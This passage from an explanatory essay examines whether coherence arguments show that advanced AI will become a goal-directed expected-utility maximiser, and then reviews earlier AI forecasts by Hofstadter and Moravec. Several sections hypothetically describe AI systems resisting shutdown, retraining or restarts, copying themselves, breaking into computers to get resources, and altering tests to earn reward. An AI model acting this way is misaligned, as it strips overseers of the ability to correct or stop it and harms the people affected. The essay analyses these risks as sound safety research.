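- **1B:** a 90 percent chance of 5 million dollars.
- **2A:** a 50 percent chance of 1 million dollars.
- **2B:** a 45 percent chance of 5 million dollars.

Most people choose 1A over 1B, and most choose 2B over 2A. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing 1A means that u(1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u(5 million). Choosing 2B means that 0.45 × u(5 million) is greater than 0.5 × u(1 million). Doubling both sides shows that 0.9 × u(5 million) is greater than u(1 million), which contradicts the first inequality, so no utilities fit both choices.

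Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining a switch with two settings, A and B. Someone will toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets gamble 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, setting A is equivalent to gamble 2A and setting B to gamble 2B. The player prefers 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin comes up tails, the player now prefers the certain million from 1A and pays another penny to move the switch back.

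This money pump only works on a player who considers each offer without thinking about later ones. Someone who knew they would switch back on tails would have no reason to pay the first penny. Whether an agent with strange preferences loses anything can therefore depend on how far ahead it looks.

Similar arguments, called *Dutch books*, apply to beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. Someone offers it four-fifths of an apple if the coin lands heads and four-fifths of an apple if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and loses a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin lands.

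### From lost dollars to a forecast

To extend these examples to advanced AI, Yudkowsky relies on such losses being easy to notice. An agent that keeps taking taxis in a circle may see that it is wasting money and change its habits. If it doesn't, its programmers may correct it, or a training process that rewards good results may make the habit rarer. The agent or its programmers can make these changes without caring about axioms, as long as they dislike losing 150 dollars for nothing.

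He does not expect perfect coherence, because it would take too much computation for any real system. Suppose an agent doing mathematics thinks a theorem is probably false. It then considers a lemma that would help to prove the theorem, and concludes that the lemma and the theorem are probably both true. It has given a higher probability to two claims together than it gave to one of them a moment earlier, without learning anything new about the world. An advanced agent may do this often, because it can't think of every lemma in advance.

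The forecast on Arbital is therefore only that people will not be able to predict any specific incoherence that leaves a sufficiently optimised agent worse off. If a mistake is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent can foresee it too, and if the loss is large enough to matter, the agent has a reason to correct it. Similarly, weaker chess players could not reliably predict where Deep Blue would go wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that we should treat an advanced agent as coherent unless we can see its choices going round in circles. He adds that no rival to expected utility has as many separate arguments supporting it.

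He also lists some ways in which the forecast could fail:

- An incoherence may do the agent no harm, so nobody would spend even a little computing power on removing it.
- The pressures that made the agent powerful may consistently miss some kind of incoherence, and so may the agent itself.
- Developers may get a powerful system by running known algorithms on a vast amount of hardware, and then prevent it from changing itself.
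- There may be a better theory of decision-making that nobody has discovered yet.

Yudkowsky once estimated a 75 percent probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten human survival would have been under strong and general optimisation pressure. He also warned developers against safety plans that would fail catastrophically if the coherence forecast were wrong.

### Preferences with gaps in them

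In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) checked the theorems that such arguments cite. None of them shows that every agent who isn't an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to expected utility but contains nothing about losses. Dutch books do involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

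Yudkowsky thought the real argument was Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. The theorem does concern dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them. In a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky had called his own examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

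Money pumps are also arguments, not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how the agent will respond to offers. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for the axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If nothing forces an agent to have complete preferences, those arguments don't apply to it.

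Completeness requires that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent, which is called a *preferential gap*. Someone offered two identical pots of ten dollars will be indifferent, and adding a dollar to one pot will make them prefer it. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. An agent with a preferential gap will still choose an option if it has to, so its choice doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

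The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus 1 dollar (A−), but has no preference between either of them and the album (B). No scale of value can represent these preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, A and B would have equal utility, and so would B and A−. A and A− would then have equal utility too, but the agent prefers A.

An agent like this can lose money. Say it owns A, an egg and a dollar, and someone offers B in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. If someone then offers to swap B for A−, the egg alone, it may accept again, and it will have lost the dollar.

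But the agent's preferences don't make it accept both swaps. Thornley suggests that it can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps B, which it doesn't consider worse than A. The same policy protects it against every money pump for completeness.

Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can work back from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the policy caused a conflict. The agent has given up A and must now choose between X and Y. It prefers A to X, so the policy excludes X, but the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, it also prefers A to Y. Both X and Y are therefore worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this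 choice would have kept A.

A defender of the coherence argument can reply that Yudkowsky's forecast was about how agents look to us. An observer who watched this agent swap A for B and then refuse A− could not tell it apart from an expected utility maximiser that liked B at least as much as A. To find the gap, the observer would have to restart the agent many times. The agent might then choose B over A in one run and A− over B in another.

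The policy also has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, and if it doesn't know its future offers, it may be left with only bad ones. Thornley blames such losses on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. That is a fair defence of the agent's rationality, but developers who saw the losses might still train away the gaps in its preferences.

The gaps could matter a great deal in practice. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down tonight and running until morning. If running until morning becomes worth one extra dollar, the agent will prefer it, and will have a reason to resist shutdown if resisting costs less than a dollar. An agent with a gap between the two options might not respond to the extra dollar. Predictions that AI systems will resist their operators therefore depend heavily on completeness, the assumption that an agent has no such gaps.

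### A utility function for every behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a problem that would remain even if every capable agent satisfied all four axioms. Whatever an agent does, there is some utility function that its behaviour maximises. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the robot's next action, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

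The robot scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises U. A similar function can be written for a rock, or for the agent that pays 3 dollars to get back to A. A forecaster must already know everything the robot will do to write down U, and so learns nothing new from the fact that the robot maximises it.

Grace (2021) restates the objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped the traveller, because she wanted a trip to Paris. Similarly, the agent in the taxis might just enjoy the ride.

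If utility can depend on entire histories, the axioms are compatible with any behaviour we observe. An obvious repair is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. The taxi passenger would then count as irrational, since the world at the end is the same except for the missing 150 dollars. But the restriction would also rule out some sensible goals. An author may hope that at least one person will read her book every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether she succeeded. A pianist may want to play a whole sonata, not just its last chord.

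Shah also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can foresee the exact result of everything it does. Independence and continuity are about probabilities, so they would hardly matter. The axioms would require little more than that the AI's preferences form a ranking. People who fear AI presumably think it would be dangerous in that world too, but nobody could derive the danger from the fact that its preferences form a ranking.

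*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but objects that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace describes in detail what such a connection might be. She agrees that coherence doesn't make any behaviour impossible. But coherence could still affect which behaviours are likely, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

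Her other reply is that an agent may be incoherent inside even if its behaviour could be interpreted as coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for something no better than the original membership. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the program's actual goals are for its user to have money and a good membership, and it weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, so both the program and its developers have a reason to change how it chooses.

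Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes more consistent, it will more likely settle on a rate of about twelve than come to value some exact sequence of trades. It will then want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it. She is careful not to claim too much, because nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to do so and still give inconsistent answers to Allais's gambles. If a system has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it directly.

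A less drastic way to repair the definition of an outcome is to count two histories as different outcomes only if some developer, training process or other source of selection might favor one over the other. Nobody cares which random pattern a robot twitches in, so no utility function could reward one exact pattern, and Shah's trick fails. The author's thousand years of readers would still count. But the argument now depends on what developers and training processes favor. Shah thinks people will probably build AI systems with goals. He thinks the evidence for this comes from facts about people and the systems they build, and that the theorem adds nothing to it.

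### Is it worth the trouble to be coherent?

The philosopher Adam Bales accepts much of this and also questions whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation at all. He starts with continuity, because no true money pump exploits agents that violate it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but considers C so terrible that it won't accept even a tiny risk of it to get A. This agent will pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 percent or one in a trillion. It never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. An AI designed to prevent suffering might behave like this if it considered some amount of suffering infinitely bad.

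Bales then points to successful organisations that break the axioms. Suppose three company directors are deciding where to open an office. Alice ranks Italy above Spain and Spain above France. Bob's order is Spain, France, Italy, and Carol's is France, Italy, Spain. Each director's ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer Spain to France, France to Italy, and Italy to Spain. Many boards still decide by majority vote, even though their companies face intense competition. Either the inconsistency does companies little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

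Competition may make a firm act much like a profit maximiser in its markets while its board still has circular preferences about where to put an office. The board votes once and signs a lease, so it never keeps switching from one location to another.

Greater intelligence may even make coherence harder. Researchers have found that many animals fit the axioms at least approximately, while people break them. This is possibly because people notice more about each option and care about more of what they notice, so they have more preferences to keep consistent. A more intelligent AI could have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

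An AI may also gain little from being immune to money pumps. To run one, somebody has to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them, and have something the AI wants to trade for. Someone who meets these conditions could probably find an easier method. Fraudsters use false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Both methods work even on perfectly coherent agents. A developer with limited time might therefore protect an AI better by teaching it finance than by removing its circular preferences.

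Bales also describes a problem that arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying to make things worse. An incoherent agent therefore won't always want to produce a coherent successor.

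Part of the reply to Bales is that many losses, like those of the taxi passenger and the hospital administrator, don't require an exploiter. Yudkowsky similarly says in a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that the lost penny can stand for time that an agent spends going in circles and that nobody gains. Bales's remarks about fraudsters don't apply to this kind of waste. An AI that ran hospitals for years could lose many lives through inconsistent spending, even if nobody tried to trick it.

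Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument is plausible. Pressure to perform well should bring AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet or where someone might exploit them. This is close to what Yudkowsky claimed on Arbital, since he had already allowed for harmless inconsistencies and limits on computation. They differ mainly in how much inconsistency they expect to remain. Yudkowsky treats coherence as the default assumption about an advanced agent, while Bales would use expected utility as one of several models, each of which might mislead.

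### What else a forecaster has to assume

The AI system that runs a company's warehouses could satisfy all four axioms whether it wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, follow the staff manual to the letter, or have its lorries leave in alphabetical order. To predict what it will do, a forecaster needs several further assumptions about its goals.

The goals have to last, and the axioms don't guarantee this because they concern an agent's preferences at a single moment. A system could have one consistent set of preferences on Monday and another on Tuesday, and it might then spend Tuesday undoing Monday's work. A system that expected this would have a reason to bargain with its later self, but only if it cared on Monday about what would happen on Tuesday.

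The goals also have to concern results. A system whose goal is to get parcels delivered will look for new ways to deliver them, but one whose goal is to follow the manual may be indifferent to what happens after it has followed every instruction, even if its preferences are perfectly consistent. Developers can create a system between these two by rewarding it for good results and penalising it for breaking rules.

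Past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour only if the system's goals are fairly simple. If a system has chosen the faster route a thousand times, its choices fit both a utility function that always favours fast routes and one that favours fast routes until next Thursday and slow ones afterwards. The axioms give no reason to prefer the simpler explanation, so a forecaster needs other grounds for predicting that the system will keep choosing the faster route, perhaps knowledge of how engineers trained it.

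We can predict that a system will seek resources only if more resources would help it achieve its goals. A system that wants to deliver a thousand parcels by Friday, and has enough lorries, gains little from a second warehouse. If it always prefers more deliveries to fewer, it could keep benefiting from additional warehouses.

The system must also understand the options that the prediction is about. Chess programs are far better than people at winning, and they can often play better with more memory. But no chess program is known to have shut down other software on its computer to get more memory. A chess program chooses only among moves on the board, and its model of the game doesn't include the rest of the computer.

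Suppose all these assumptions hold for the warehouse system, and that it wants to deliver as many parcels as possible over the next ten years and understands that its owners may switch it off. It then has a reason to stop them from doing so, as Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence predicts. But this conclusion comes almost entirely from what the system wants and knows. If it also had circular preferences about which brand of packing tape to use, it would waste some money on tape but still have the same reason to stay switched on.

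## Would training and competition produce rational agents anyway?

Even if no theorem forces an AI system to be rational, the way people build and use it might. Grace notes that coherence arguments describe incentives, which only have an effect if something responds to them. The system might change itself, the people and training processes that produce it might change it, or rivals might do better because they waste less. She calls these pressures *coherence forces*, and they can range from strong to too weak to matter.

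A system can also become more consistent without becoming more focused on results, like the warehouse system that follows its manual exactly. Forecasters who expect a rational agent therefore also need a reason to think it will have goals about results. The length of the tasks people give AI may be one such reason.

### Systems that improve themselves

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case that AI systems would correct themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain *drives*, meaning tendencies that they will show unless something explicitly counteracts them. He had ten minutes to present the argument at a conference, and the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), goes roughly as follows:

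1. A system with a goal can act on its own software as well as on the world. A faster algorithm would help with everything it did from then on, so improving itself is unusually valuable.
2. A careless change could alter its goal, and it would then spend the rest of its existence working for something else. It therefore has a reason to study its own design, and to write out its goal explicitly, before it changes anything.
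3. When it studies itself, it will find irrationalities such as circular preferences. These waste resources, so it will remove them if that isn't too expensive.
4. The limit of this process is an expected utility maximiser.

Omohundro observes that competitors in a market or in nature also punish irrationality, but only the weaknesses they are already exploiting. A system that inspects itself can look for weaknesses nobody has found yet. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

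His example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.

| Drive | Why it helps the robot win | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-protection** | An unplugged robot wins no games | Stop anyone who tries to unplug it, and keep copies of itself elsewhere |
| **Keeping its goal** | A robot that also wanted to play checkers would play less chess | Resist attempts to reprogram it |
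| **Resources** | It needs computing power to search for moves, and money buys chess tutors | Break into computers or rob banks |
| **Efficiency** | A better algorithm helps in every later game | Shift computing power to whichever part of itself would gain most |

A robot whose goal was to prove theorems would have reasons to do nearly all of the same things. This is instrumental convergence, with the addition that self-improvement makes a system rational enough to act on those reasons.

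But agents don't always pursue what would help them achieve their goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will seek it. Most people could do more of what they want with more money, but few rob banks. They care about other things that a robbery would damage, and most never consider it. Omohundro's chess robot has no such restraint because he gave it only one goal. He proposes giving such systems cooperative goals too, backed by laws and enforcement.

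Omohundro also describes cases in which a system might let its goals change. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one with enemies might deter them by giving itself a desire for revenge that they could see.

Omohundro's argument can't explain where a system's goal comes from, because he defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish a goal. The argument also requires a system that can change itself, and an ordinary language model can't rewrite its own network while it works for a customer. Omohundro expected that developers might forbid self-modification, but he thought the ban would fail because a capable system would look for a way around it, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work. A model that helps train its successor would have a similar opportunity, but it would still need a reason to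 take it.

### What developers and customers select

Developers can make the corrections instead. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, asks readers to imagine designing Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Mistakes could kill many people, so the designers have a strong reason to make the system as good as they can. If it fired three interceptors at a rocket heading for an empty field and none at one heading for a school, they would fix it.

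Such corrections bring a system closer to what its developers want, which does not always make it coherent. Grace imagines someone who refuses to pay 13 dollars for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for 15 dollars because it is Tuesday. The AI's preferences may be consistent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, but its owner will still want to change it, because the two of them together could have done better. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page written mainly by Grace, adds that such pressure from an outsider makes a system more coherent only to the extent that the outsider's own preferences are more coherent than the system's. A company whose sales team rewards speed and whose lawyers reward caution, for example, may train both preferences into the same model.

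Competition between finished systems might also favor rational agents. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different opinions about everything. The company tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next, so it would waste more than a rival with one steady policy.

But customers may not want a general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of technology, has described how superhuman ability could come from many narrow services that each do one kind of task. A firm could buy route planning and demand forecasts separately and leave the decisions to a manager. This arrangement becomes less attractive as decisions become more frequent, because the firm has to wait for the manager while a rival's system makes decisions automatically.

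### Why long tasks might require planning

The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor argues that some tasks favor systems that choose actions by their effects. A system can multiply large numbers without considering consequences, but people judge a sink repair by whether the sink works afterwards. A plumber who finds a corroded pipe behind the wall has to change the plan, and a system that considers effects can do this better than one that follows a script. If a task's result is a year away, it helps to consider effects a year ahead.

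Taylor thinks that planning also helps with hard intellectual problems, even when their solutions have nothing to do with the physical world. A computer can check a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem line by line, but someone looking for the proof has to decide which ideas to spend another month on. She thinks any system that solves hard enough problems will have to choose its own thoughts partly by where they are likely to lead.

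Taylor is less confident about the next step, that a system with general planning abilities may start to care about things outside its task. She gives the example of animals bred to solve problems, which would certainly want things besides solutions. But she admits that this is a poor analogy for most machine learning, where training selects much more directly for good performance on the task.

Without that step, the argument gives reason to expect planning only for as long as the task lasts. A system that plans carefully until Friday's deadline may have no preference about what happens on Saturday, which would limit how much it benefits from acquiring resources.

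Taylor thought her argument mostly didn't apply to the language models of the time. A model trained to predict the next token isn't rewarded for predicting one token badly to make later ones easier, and training removes any tendency to do so. She didn't expect this kind of training to produce powerful agents with long-term goals of their own. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose developers reward it for the outcome of a long project.

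### A week of software

Suppose a company trains a language model on software projects that would take a person a week, and rewards it at the end of each attempt if its program passes a set of tests. The model is inconsistent in a way that wastes work. It rewrites a component to make it faster but harder to read, and later rewrites it to make it readable but slow. It may do this several times in one project.

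AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before an incentive to be coherent has any effect. They can hold for the system itself or for someone with power over it, such as its developers.

During training, attempts that contain the circle run out of time more often, so the training program makes the circle less likely even if nobody recognises it. Once the model is in use, it would have to detect the inconsistency in its own record of the project.

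**The loss has to be large enough to affect training.** Say the model passes 60 percent of the time without the detour and 30 percent with it. About 20 attempts of each kind would show the difference fairly reliably. If the detour only lowers the pass rate to 59 percent, it would take about 19,000 attempts of each kind. Training has to learn from equally noisy results, even though it doesn't run a statistical test, and attempts at week-long projects are expensive.

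**The loss has to lead to a correction.** An agent that considers each trade an improvement might conclude that the whole series was good, even though it ended up poorer. The coding model could likewise approve of every rewrite. Training avoids this problem because the reward depends on the tests, not on the model's opinion. But the model could also get its reward by altering the tests, and then the detour wouldn't reduce its reward.

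**Something has to be able to change the preference.** Training can do this by changing the network. The finished model can only leave itself a note not to rewrite the component again, and the note stops helping when the project ends.

Training should therefore remove inconsistencies that often ruin projects but leave many others in place. The same model might manage a week's work very well and still have circular preferences about where to go on holiday, because that kind of inconsistency rarely makes a project fail. Whether consistency learned in one area carries over to others is an empirical question that the four conditions don't answer.

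People still fail on Allais's gambles, which suggests that these forces can be weak, but Grace gives a reason not to rely too heavily on that example. Computers have done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The forces are stronger when a system is easier to change, and a network is much easier to retrain than a person.

### What pushes the other way

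Developers can reward each step instead of the final result. For example, a second model could grade each change to the code as it is made. The coding model would gain nothing from a change that looks bad at first but helps later in the week, so it would have less reason to plan. But somebody still has to divide the week's work into sensible steps, and Taylor points out that this is part of the work people wanted the system to do.

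Good habits may also be enough for a model to perform well. A model that has learned to run the tests after every change will catch many of its mistakes, whether or not it has anything we could call a goal. After thousands of similar projects, it might rarely meet a situation where planning from scratch would work better than its habits. It would do worse on an unusual project, where the pressure to plan should be strongest.

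Full rationality is also extraordinarily expensive. Omohundro's slides for *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) put the cost of calculating a fully rational action at around

N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ

steps, where N is the number of moments at which the system acts, S is the number of things it might observe at each moment, and A is the number of actions it can choose from. With ten of each, the total is 10²¹ steps. A computer that did a billion steps a second would need about 30,000 years, and adding an eleventh moment would multiply the work by 110.

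The slides therefore show a series of designs that need less computing power than full rationality. With very little computing power, the best a system can do is take the same action every time. As computing power increases, it can react to what it observes, then learn, remember particular episodes and deliberate. It approaches full rationality only at the highest levels of computing power. This fits Omohundro's condition that self-correction must not use too many resources. At any given level of resources, it may be sensible to leave some inconsistencies in place.

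Finally, developers often want predictable tools. A firm that lets an AI system run its payroll wants it to stop where instructed, even when continuing would save money, and may accept a less effective system in exchange. This preference discourages single-minded pursuit of results but not consistency, because a tool that behaves the same way every day is easier to trust. Developers could end up with very consistent systems that are not especially goal-directed.

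### The case against "strong coherence"

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the pseudonymous DragonGod argues that forecasters have been studying the wrong kind of agent, one that is *strongly coherent*. Such an agent always picks roughly the action with the highest expected value under a single, unchanging utility function. No known animal, including humans, works like this. Evolution selected mammals for reproducing, but they came to value play and friendship for their own sake. DragonGod prefers shard theory, in which values influence decisions differently depending on the context. DragonGod also describes intelligent systems as using whatever kinds of thinking were associated with past success.

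If that is right, many of these systems will still avoid obvious waste, but they won't replace their values with a single scale. DragonGod asks believers in strong coherence to produce systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater size. DragonGod describes the whole post as low-confidence speculation.

One reader replied that goal-directedness could be natural even if DragonGod is right about values. An agent with many values would gradually stop them from interfering with each other, at least where it cared about the result. It would not want to become a maximiser in every area, because that would mean giving up things it values now.

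Another reader objected that agents with messy values might still build strongly coherent ones. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable system directly, and that existing training processes don't produce maximisers. The reader replied that people or AIs might learn how within a few years, since they can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans, even if this is inefficient. But if the scores come from the same messy mind, the loop may still choose inconsistently, however carefully it compares them, because the mind may score the same plan differently on different days.

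Yudkowsky's own forecast depends on a related condition, that a powerful system is "sufficiently optimized", which it might not be. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to expect that it will be. The practical ways of making a powerful system involve strong and general optimisation, and a powerful system would probably then optimise itself. Developers would have to avoid both to build a powerful system that the forecast doesn't cover, and Yudkowsky thinks self-optimisation would be harder to prevent.

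Language models don't fit this proviso neatly. They seem to fit the exception that Arbital describes, because they owe much of their power to huge amounts of computing applied to fairly simple training methods, and a finished model doesn't normally retrain itself. But training is still strong optimisation, since it adjusts billions of numbers to improve performance on an enormous range of text and tasks. It only optimises what the loss and the rewards measure, though, so the circular preferences about holidays could survive it.

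### Can a next-word predictor be an agent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein says he thinks more training can't make language models ideally rational. An ideally rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, whereas a language model produces text according to how probable it is as a continuation. Goldstein argues that producing text this way can't reliably imitate choosing by expected value.

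Suppose a model's answers about three options reflect these probabilities:

| Order of preference | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0.4 |
| B, then C, then A | 0.2 |
| C, then A, then B | 0.2 |
| C, then B, then A | 0.2 |

A user asks about each pair of options in a separate conversation, and the software always picks the more probable answer. The model chooses A over B because rankings with A above B have a total probability of 0.6. It also chooses B over C and C over A, because the rankings that support each of those choices also total 0.6. Its preferences are circular for the same reason as those of the three directors who voted on where to open an office.

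Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent with meaning, so that "yes" to a question is as probable as "no" to its opposite. He also assumes that the model spreads its probability over enough different orders. He defends the second assumption by pointing out that human writing is varied, so a model that predicts it well has to remain uncertain.

The second assumption is less likely to hold after post-training, because post-training can make a model much more certain of its answers. If a single order has a probability above 0.5, always picking the more probable answer never produces a circle. Most software instead draws answers at random according to their probabilities, so some circles remain. With a probability of 0.9 on one order and 0.1 on its reverse, three separate questions produce a circle 9 percent of the time, and at 0.99 and 0.01 they do so about 1 percent of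 the time. Goldstein's title may still be correct, but a forecaster needs to know how far the model is from ideal, and his argument doesn't give a minimum distance.

His examples also have the model answer immediately. A model that first writes out the expected value of each option may have almost no uncertainty left when it answers, although it could do the calculation differently next time.

Goldstein accepts that the problem can disappear within one conversation, because a model that can read its earlier answers can keep to them. He therefore distinguishes the underlying model, which may have no stable preferences, from a *context agent* that forms during a conversation and ends with it. Such an agent might resist a restart, because its successor would run on the same network but could settle on different preferences. Goldstein also suggests that shorter conversations may be safer. People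 could use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI, but this would stop working if its preferences settled during a long conversation.

This makes his limit least relevant to the systems that Taylor's argument is about. A coding model that works for a week and can consult a record of its decisions has a reason to be consistent and the means to do so. The limit applies more strongly to a thousand copies of the model that start separate projects and never see each other's work.

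### Predictions that researchers can test

If training and competition push AI systems towards rational agency, more capable models should have more consistent preferences than weaker ones. They should give compatible answers when a researcher rewords a question or asks it in a new conversation. Consistency should improve first in areas where inconsistency has reduced a model's reward. A model might also sound consistent because it has learned to imitate a consistent person, so researchers could test the same model before and after the stage of training that uses rewards to find out whether reward is responsible.

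The second prediction is that models on longer tasks should more often try to get extra computing time, money or permissions without being told to. This alone wouldn't show planning, because a model could have picked up the habit from human programmers, who also seek faster machines. To test for planning, a researcher could give the model two long tasks that look alike, but make extra computing power useful for only one of them. A model that plans from its goal should ask for more only when it helps, while a model that acts from habit would probably ask both times.

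## How earlier forecasts of AI thinking turned out

People were predicting how machines would think long before anyone could run tests like these, and some of their predictions can now be checked. Suppose a forecaster said in 1990 that machines would write good essays in 2060. She was wrong about the date but might still be right about how such a machine thinks, so her mistake counts little against the template she used unless abilities also arrived in an order that it ruled out. Suppose her colleague said that a machine would have to live among people for years before it could write a good essay. He was wrong about the kind of mind required, so his mistake counts directly against his template.

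### The chess program that would rather discuss poetry

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He expected a program that good to have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

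Hofstadter thought real intelligence depended on the ability to step back from a task and examine it, and that a program with this ability would not be limited to chess. He also had evidence from Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion. Strong players recognise a kind of position at a glance and know what sort of plan it needs. The programs of the 1970s instead searched through huge numbers of moves, and the best of them played like good amateurs. Hearst argued that programs would never match the best human players without a general ability to see patterns.

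Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching faster, and all it could do was produce extraordinarily good moves. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed questions about chess that Deep Blue could not answer, such as what checkmate is and whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter gave no date, so his forecast was wrong only about the kind of mind that could play chess well. He correctly described how people play chess but wrongly inferred that any equally good player must have the same abilities as people.

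Davis, writing after the 1996 match, still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won that match by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. Davis added that a reasoner who can abstract will always be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't, whoever wins at chess, so his argument already allowed for Kasparov's defeat in the rematch. This may well be true, but no chess match could refute it, and it differs from Hofstadter's 1979 claim.

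Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. His forecast about music also looked wrong after a lecture he gave at the Eastman School of Music, where a pianist played one mazurka by Chopin and one by a computer program called EMI. Many of the teachers there mistook the program's piece for Chopin's.

Language models then contradicted Hofstadter's expectations about both the speed of AI progress and the kind of mind that could think deeply. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces parts of a June 2023 interview in which he says he had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. He also says he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals run in only one direction. Some readers replied that a language model does contain a loop, because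 it reads back each token it has written before producing the next. That loop is narrow compared with the connections in a brain, so Hofstadter's surprise was still reasonable.

### What is hard for people and easy for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned from the human mind to predict that machines would be unlike people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*.

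Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for about a billion years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they seem effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it feels difficult only because we are still bad at it.

If he was right, forecasters can use the simple rule that machines will first learn the skills people find hard. Machines would then learn to do scientific research before they learned to fold clothes.

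In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox predicts nothing. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and Narayanan thinks it looks true because of which tasks AI researchers talk about.

To see how this could happen, imagine 400 tasks, with 100 in each of these groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
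|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs |

Across all 400 tasks, knowing that people find a task hard does not help a forecaster predict whether machines will. But researchers find tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, too dull to discuss, and they have made almost no progress on tasks that are hard for both, such as those involving hit songs. If they leave out those two groups, the remaining 200 tasks fit Moravec's rule perfectly, because each is either easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse.

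This is a good argument against using the rule to predict the next breakthrough. But the simpler assumption, that whatever is hard for people will be hard for machines, would still be wrong for half of the 400 tasks. Moravec's examples remain useful evidence against that assumption, even if they don't show which tasks will be the exceptions.

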